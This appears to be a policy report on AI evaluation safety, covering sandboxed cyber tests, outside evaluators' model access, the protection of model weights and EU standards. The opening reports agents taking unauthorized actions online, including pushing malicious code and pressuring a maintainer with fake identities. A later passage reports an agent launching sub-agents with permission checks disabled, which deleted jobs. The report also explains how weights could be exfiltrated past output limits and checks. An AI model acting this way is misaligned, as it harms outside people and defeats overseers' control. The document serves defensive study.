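AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models between 25 and 28 July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

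Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, out of its 43, and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and these counts can't be read as rates of misbehaviour.

AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it seem that the agents had to go beyond the intended task to complete the challenge.

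AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no live monitor designed for the evaluation. It is now building one, along with finer controls on network traffic and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

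### Faults of configuration and faults of design

Irregular's open connection was a configuration error, meaning the environment differed from the plan. A tester could have found it before the run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. The check takes seconds, and a program can repeat it throughout the run in case somebody changes a setting.

The same check would not have helped AISI, whose plan included internet access. It would not have helped OpenAI either, because the agents had no direct connection and the package service was where its engineers intended. To find design faults like these, someone has to ask before the test what a very capable and persistent agent could do with each thing it can reach, and what would happen if any one barrier failed.

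Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is probably true. But it also admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. That was a design flaw, because one wrong setting was enough to expose the internet to a model with reduced safeguards.

Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each failed independently in one run out of 100, all three would fail together in one run out of a million, but if they all depended on the same contractor's settings, they could fail together in one run out of 100. The one-in-a-million figure is optimistic even for independent barriers, because an agent that searches for weaknesses doesn't run into them at random. Monitors can also share a weakness with the model. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event,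 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, whereas a network filter doesn't depend on that claim.

### Realism and isolation

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may miss what a model could help them do. If an offline test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer may release the model, and the danger then comes from every user who wants to misuse it instead of from one laboratory.

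Testers have reason to isolate a model because they run the test to find out what it can do, so they can't assume beforehand that it is too weak to cause harm outside the test. The people who might be harmed have not agreed to take part and may not know a test is under way. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

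Testers can often keep much of the realism without connecting agents to the internet. If agents need the internet only to download tools, engineers can copy a large collection of software in advance and give each run its own copy on a server with no outside link. By contrast, many runs shared OpenAI's package service, and it could fetch new software from outside. An agent with a sealed copy cannot get a tool that nobody thought to include, which may lower its score.

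An institute could measure how much the score falls by running the same model on the same challenge with a sealed copy and with supervised internet access. As with the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, about 40 runs of each kind should be enough to detect a large difference. If the results were similar, the institute would have little reason to allow internet access for that kind of task.

AISI and Anthropic now both treat internet access as an exception. For unreleased models, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. Both have to happen quickly. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a malicious software package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A person who took 30 minutes to assess an alert might have been too late to protect some of them, so a test with a live connection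 needs a monitor that can block an action before it happens.

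## Giving outside testers access to a model

A sandbox can make a test safe, but how much an outside tester learns depends on how much access to the model the developer provides. A tester who can only send questions to a model learns less than one who can retrain it or read its internal calculations. But each increase in access also gives the tester something a competitor would want. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them may train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

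Until recently, outside testing put one side at risk, because either the evaluator had to give the developer its prompts or the developer had to give the evaluator the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

### What each level of access shows

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide model access into *black-box* (questions and answers), *grey-box* (some internal signals) and *white-box* (everything, including the ability to retrain the model). In practice, there are finer steps:

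| Access | What a tester can find | What a tester can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public version | Harmful answers that a customer could get, ways around the safeguards | Abilities that refusals hide |
| Questions with safeguards off | Something closer to the model's full ability | Whether the safeguards work |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure was a refusal, a deliberate underperformance or a real limit | Anything the model doesn't write down |
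| Probabilities of possible answers | Rare answers, small differences between versions | Abilities that appear only after more training |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that somebody could bring out by retraining the model | How the model produces its answers |
| Weights and internals | Signs of hidden knowledge, weaknesses that questions would rarely reveal | How the company trained, monitored and used the model |
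| Presence inside the company | Training records, incidents, decisions | Whatever staff conceal or never recorded |

Testers learn most about safeguards by comparing a model with and without them. If the unprotected version gives usable answers to 80 of 100 dangerous requests and the public version answers two, the model has a dangerous ability that the safeguards mostly block. An official who saw only one of these results could misjudge the model. Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some of their outer safeguards when they tested each other's public models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

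Testers can measure rare behaviour more easily if they can see the probability a model calculates for every possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester could ask 10,000 times and never see it. With access to the probabilities, the tester can feed in the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its words, which takes one pass instead of thousands. The result covers only that exact wording, so it understates the risk. Developers hesitate to release these probabilities because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

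Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can restore an ability that a model refuses to use or hides. But if the training examples contain dangerous knowledge, the result is ambiguous, because the tester may have taught the model something new.

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would most weaken a refusal, instead of guessing. The tester can also look for patterns in the model's internal calculations that appear when it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which access to internal states gave more robust results than questions alone.

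Testers cannot answer questions about a company by studying a copy of its model. For example, a tester with OpenAI's weights could not have learned from them that staff had seen an agent reach the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, because that information was in messages and people's memories.

Testers also need enough time and background information. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A tester with so little time may have to choose between repeating a test that gave a surprising result and running the next one.

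### A test that hides both sides' secrets

A trusted execution environment can hold a secret model and a secret test together. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. *Start.* The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them starts a TEE on a rented GPU. That party can switch the TEE off but gets no other special power over it.
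2. *Attestation.* Each side checks the TEE's signed report of the software it has loaded.
3. *Practice copies.* Each side may supply a fake model or fake questions in the right format, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
4. *Loading.* The developer sends the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator sends the questions and the scoring code. Both encrypt what they send so that only the TEE can read it.
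5. *Approval.* Each side reviews the other's code, and the TEE runs nothing until both have approved.
6. *Result.* The TEE runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Approval is the difficult step. The developer's code could secretly forward the questions, and the evaluator's "scoring" code could copy out the weights, so each side wants to read the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. These are basic operations from public software, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send data out of the TEE.

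The result could still leak information, and a larger result could leak more. A count of failures out of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry only about ten bits, while the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes. But an evaluator who receives only a count cannot check whether the scorer misread an answer. Releasing the full answers would improve the audit, though it could also leak more information.

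### The pilots

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The partners relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to check the attestation. Because the model and data were already public, nobody would have lost anything if the protection had failed.

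In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's TEEs, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, generating 100,000 tokens of test answers would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. A similar processor outside the TEE produced only 2.04 tokens per second, so most of the delay came from the lack of a GPU.

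Processing 100,000 tokens with the TEE cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but according to its price table, that figure is for ordinary processors without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Compressing the model also lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an auditor would have measured a slightly worse model than the original. Everyone had to trust Amazon, which supplied the hardware.

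A developer could load a well-behaved model for the audit and sell a different one. To guard against this, Schnabl and colleagues would publish the audit result with a hash of the audited weights. A TEE that later served customers could then prove that it was running weights with the same hash. This works only if the developer serves customers from TEEs.

The first pilot with real secrets on both sides was in 2026. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied unused questions from a benchmark called AILuminate, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions on harmful content. Trask and colleagues say that the TEE adds less than 5% to the computation, but they take the figure from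 Nvidia and don't report their own running times.

The evaluators had to trust Google in several ways:

- Part of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so nobody outside Google could fully inspect it or check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the TEE's operating system from its public source code and get an identical copy.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

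A TEE is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, and the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from it. The arrangement probably prevents questions from ending up in training data by accident, which is the more common worry, but it offers weaker protection against a developer determined to read them. Running the test in another company's cloud would help the evaluators, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

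The pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a 200-billion-parameter model would need at least five such GPUs just to hold its weights. OpenMined's 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about a model. In the US, CAISI has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research private evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

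### What laws and promises require

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. It can request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The article does not mention model weights, so a company might dispute a request for a copy.

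Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to give "appropriate" access to the outside evaluators they bring in, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On their reading, a company could follow "best practice" by letting evaluators put questions to the model while telling them very little about it. They consider black-box access suitable for a minor update, and would reserve white-box access for cases such as a large jump in ability.

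American states have concentrated on audits and auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 (The Paypers reported 2027). An audit of whether a company follows its safety procedures can rely on documents and interviews, without any testing of a model. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, which helps clients check who an auditor is but doesn't by itself give the auditor access to a model.

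The only federal arrangement is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models, have both an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and appoint a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. They also left open what an auditor may see, so a company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a firm to review its paperwork.

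Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September by promising to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company hardware and office space and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

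On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is much easier to meet than Altman's promise.

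### When the developer controls the finding

Critics object that a company can decide what an evaluator concludes by deciding what the evaluator sees. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives them some support. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

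A developer can also limit what readers learn. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project separate from the embedded team's work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

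Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is serious, and it also suits Anthropic because the same details are commercially valuable. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

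As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they are relying on METR's word. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. New evaluators, whose judgement the public has less reason to trust, therefore have less freedom to publish.

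Money and jobs can influence evaluators too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that rules out other significant business with the company under review and calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

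Another proposal would protect researchers who test models without an invitation. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop called for *safe harbours*, legal and technical protections like those security researchers already have when they report software faults. A safe harbour would stop a company from choosing who can test its models, but it would cover only what outsiders can reach, usually the public version of a model.

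AVERI proposes grading audits. Its lowest "AI Assurance Level" roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access, and audits at the highest level would be reliable enough for a treaty, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Grades would make shallow audits easier to recognise but would not oblige a company to accept a deeper one, whereas the Commission can demand access and choose the experts itself.

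## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer can choose who uses its model, and a regulator can hold the developer to its safeguards, only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. Anthropic, for example, released its model Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it invites. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of Anthropic's own risk assessment on the security blog ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra software around it to block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, without that extra software.

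A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had cost a reported $78 million. A government without the chips to train such a model could therefore still run a stolen one.

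Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors had obtained a key that let them send requests to several of its models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Because the contractors did not have the weights, they lost access to the models when they lost the key.

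Weight security matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, as AISI found, keeping a closed model's weights secret delays cyber misuse by only a few months. That delay can still be useful. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos 5 while it prepared safeguards, and started a project to help secure critical software.

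### Laws, codes and company policies

Under the EU AI Act, companies whose models pose systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). They can show they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

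In late August 2026, the Commission used its enforcement powers under the Act for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October, it was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but the Commission can now fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

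The Act may not protect the weights that most need it. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's duties apply to models on the market, and that its definition excludes models used for research and development before release. A company's most capable model is often unreleased. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because it requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

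Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest of RAND's levels, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of large research teams. But Anthropic won't commit to that level unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their protections, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some force, but the policy leaves Anthropic free to keep such a model less secure than it thinks the industry should.

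### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, sorted attackers by their resources, and described the level of security needed to stop each group. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
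| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, restricted ways to use the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, encryption while the model runs |
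| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defence |

The levels are expert judgements about what should work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, and even an excellent defence against one does not stop the others. They range from bribery to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

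Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is. That aim excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that use previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop them. RAND includes insiders at SL3, so Anthropic's stated aim seems to fall somewhat short of that level. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the protections work, because Anthropic lists ten controls but has redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six. Publishing the weaknesses would help thieves, so a regulator has good reason to ask about them privately.

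The most detailed work on the highest level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out defenses against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The goal is for developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months, so the draft concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

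### Fewer people and programs with access

The simplest defence is to let fewer people copy the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief, either willingly or through a stolen password. Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 30 would then lower the chance that at least one of them does so within a year from 63% to 3%.

Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Developers can avoid much of this conflict by having most researchers work through a program that never gives them the weights. Most researchers need a model's answers or measurements of its internal activity, and the program can provide both.

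That program then becomes a target. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in *weight enclaves*, which are isolated groups of machines on a network with no outside connections. Only code that staff had tested and signed could run there.

AI agents also need limits on their access. Anthropic disclosed a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it, because nobody was monitoring those agents. Anthropic learned of the incident only from the damage, so a similar agent with access to model weights could presumably have copied them unnoticed.

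### Encryption while the model runs

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, an attacker who controls the operating system can then copy the decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment should prevent this, because the chip receives the key only after attestation and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

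RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 they considered the technology too immature for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps besides physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to get the weights out. One remedy is to allow only a few large operations that engineers have checked separately and together, but this makes the software harder to write.

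### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, an employee who wants to move or open the weights submits a request, and the system grants access only if a colleague approves it. Anthropic included this in the protections it introduced in 2025. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would do so in about one pair in 10,000. But a thief who has recruited two employees will have one approve the other's requests, so the system should choose the approver.

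Requiring approval for access to model weights does not protect them if somebody has left a copy where it can be taken without approval. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. The approver also needs time to understand each request, and someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them.

### Limits on outgoing data

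Model weights are very large, so a developer can slow down a thief by limiting how much data leaves the building. The time needed to copy them is:

time = size in bits ÷ connection speed

One terabyte of model weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. Transferring it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second. Limiting the outgoing data rate works even against an attacker who has defeated every other defence, provided that a physical device enforces the limit and the attacker cannot change the setting.

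A popular service can't operate at 1 megabit per second. At about four bytes per token, that speed carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second for text alone. A thief who used 2% of that capacity, little enough to escape notice, could steal a terabyte in about three days. Images and video would require much higher limits.

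Compression also makes weights faster to steal. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that an attacker could compress weights to about one bit per parameter and repair some of the damage by retraining the stolen copy. If the original used 16 bits per parameter, the terabyte of weights would shrink to 62.5 gigabytes, which an attacker could transfer in just under six days even at 1 megabit per second.

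Developers can also compress the answers their service sends. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses much better than weights, so this would let them set a stricter limit. The paper also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would send it short questions, receive answers of a few bits, and write the full reply for the user. This would allow a very low limit, but users would get only as much of the stronger model's ability as fits into those short answers.

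RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and what they cost. Speed limits are most useful when somebody notices the theft before it finishes, but RAND warns that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. An intruder using the full 1 megabit per second could remove almost four terabytes in a year. The model might be out of date by then, so a limit can still reduce the value of what the thief gets.

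### Checks on what the model sends out

A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. To detect this, a trusted machine can rerun a sample of the logged requests, just as a verifier would to check declared work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. An intruder inside the company would then need an accomplice outside to send requests, and identity checks might catch the accomplice.

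In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype to check whether its service's answers come from a particular set of weights. It also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said how much hidden data the prototype would miss.

Reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves some room for cheating. If a thief could use that tolerance to hide one bit in every 100 tokens, the service with a million users would leak 500,000 bits per second, and stealing a terabyte would take about six months. The check would slow the theft considerably but not stop it. The trusted machine also needs the weights, so the developer has another copy to protect.

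None of these checks stops a customer from training a rival model on genuine answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic shortens or paraphrases some of its models' visible reasoning to make distillation less effective, but describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can pass on some of a company's know-how in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would prevent.

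### What weight security costs

Encryption inside the chip may require fairly little extra computation. Nvidia estimates at most 5%, which would mean that a developer with $3 billion worth of chips loses the use of about $150 million worth.

Isolation would probably disrupt research more. A researcher who wanted to try a small change on the full model in a weight enclave would have to wait for someone to test and sign the code. Each enclave would have to be in a single building, and anything over its data limit would have to travel on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out training one model across several sites. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites once a day. The buildings would also need shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and secure entrances like those at intelligence facilities.

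Reliability would suffer too, because RAND's proposed SL5 rules would forbid engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October, it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, though it published no figure for that effect. The prototypes largely left out the physical security that SL5 would require. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

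### Is government help necessary?

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by one of RAND's authors, proposes a national programme to achieve it.

Thiergart and colleagues are trying to find out how well companies can protect model weights without government help. Their draft has five grades of employee vetting, which they call the closest a private company can get to government security clearances. They leave open whether that is enough or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

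The case for government help is strongest for vetting staff and gathering intelligence on attacks. A company can build an isolated network, but it usually can't search intelligence files to learn whether a job applicant works for a foreign service. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company preparing only for published attacks would overlook many of them. The company would also struggle to test its defences against such attacks without a government team to simulate them.

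Government involvement also carries risks, since officials who help protect the weights might gain access to them. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services operate against targets inside its borders.

Even with help, SL5 may arrive too late. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic's deadline for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027.

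## Technical standards and the marking of AI-generated content

Laws on AI often set a requirement without defining how much is enough. The EU AI Act, for example, requires companies to protect their most capable models from cyberattack but doesn't specify the level of protection. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Nobody can check whether a system meets that requirement until someone decides what to measure, on which data, and what result is good enough. Committees of specialists write such decisions into *technical standards*.

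Suppose a firm tests two recruitment tools on 2,000 applications, of which 100 come from people a good recruiter would interview. The first tool rejects everybody, so it is right 1,900 times and its accuracy is 95%. The second finds 80 of the 100 good candidates and wrongly passes 190 of the other 1,900. It is far more useful than the first, but it is right only 1,790 times, so its accuracy is lower, at 89.5%.

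A standard on accuracy would therefore need separate limits for the two kinds of mistake, and it would have to account for chance. By the Wilson formula, finding 80 of 100 good candidates is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 71% to 87%, so a standard that required 80% would have to specify whether the measured rate or the lower end of the range must reach it. People could still argue about whether 80% is enough, but auditors would be measuring the same thing.

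### One standard from request to legal effect

The first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. It went through five stages:

1. *Request.* The Commission asked the European standards organisations for standards to support the Act. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) links EN 18286 to two such requests, M/593 and M/613.
2. *Drafting.* CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised organisations, had set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. Its working group on operational aspects wrote the draft.
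3. *Enquiry.* On 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, the draft went to national standards bodies for comment.
4. *Approval.* The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and adoption followed on 12 July.
5. *Citation.* The Commission reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 14 October 2026.

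The last stage gives the standard its legal effect. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law, which lawyers call a *presumption of conformity*. A firm that does not follow the standard has to show by other means that it meets the requirement.

The presumption for EN 18286 covers only Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is the set of procedures a firm uses to control its own work. The maker of the recruitment tool could follow EN 18286 in full and still not know whether finding 80 good candidates out of 100 is "appropriate".

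CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. This saves time, but it could give legal effect to a text with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote anyway.

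### Late standards and the postponed duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

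The official texts consistently give late standards as one reason among others. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission also mentioned missing guidance and compliance tools, and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products. The final regulation gives two main causes: the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and the late establishment of national authorities, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

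The dates suggest that the late standards would have been a serious problem on their own. Under the original timetable, the first duties would have started ten weeks before any standard had legal effect. The standard on risk management was still a draft when CEN sent it out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). But even if the standards had been on time, the authorities would still have been missing, so the original date might not have held.

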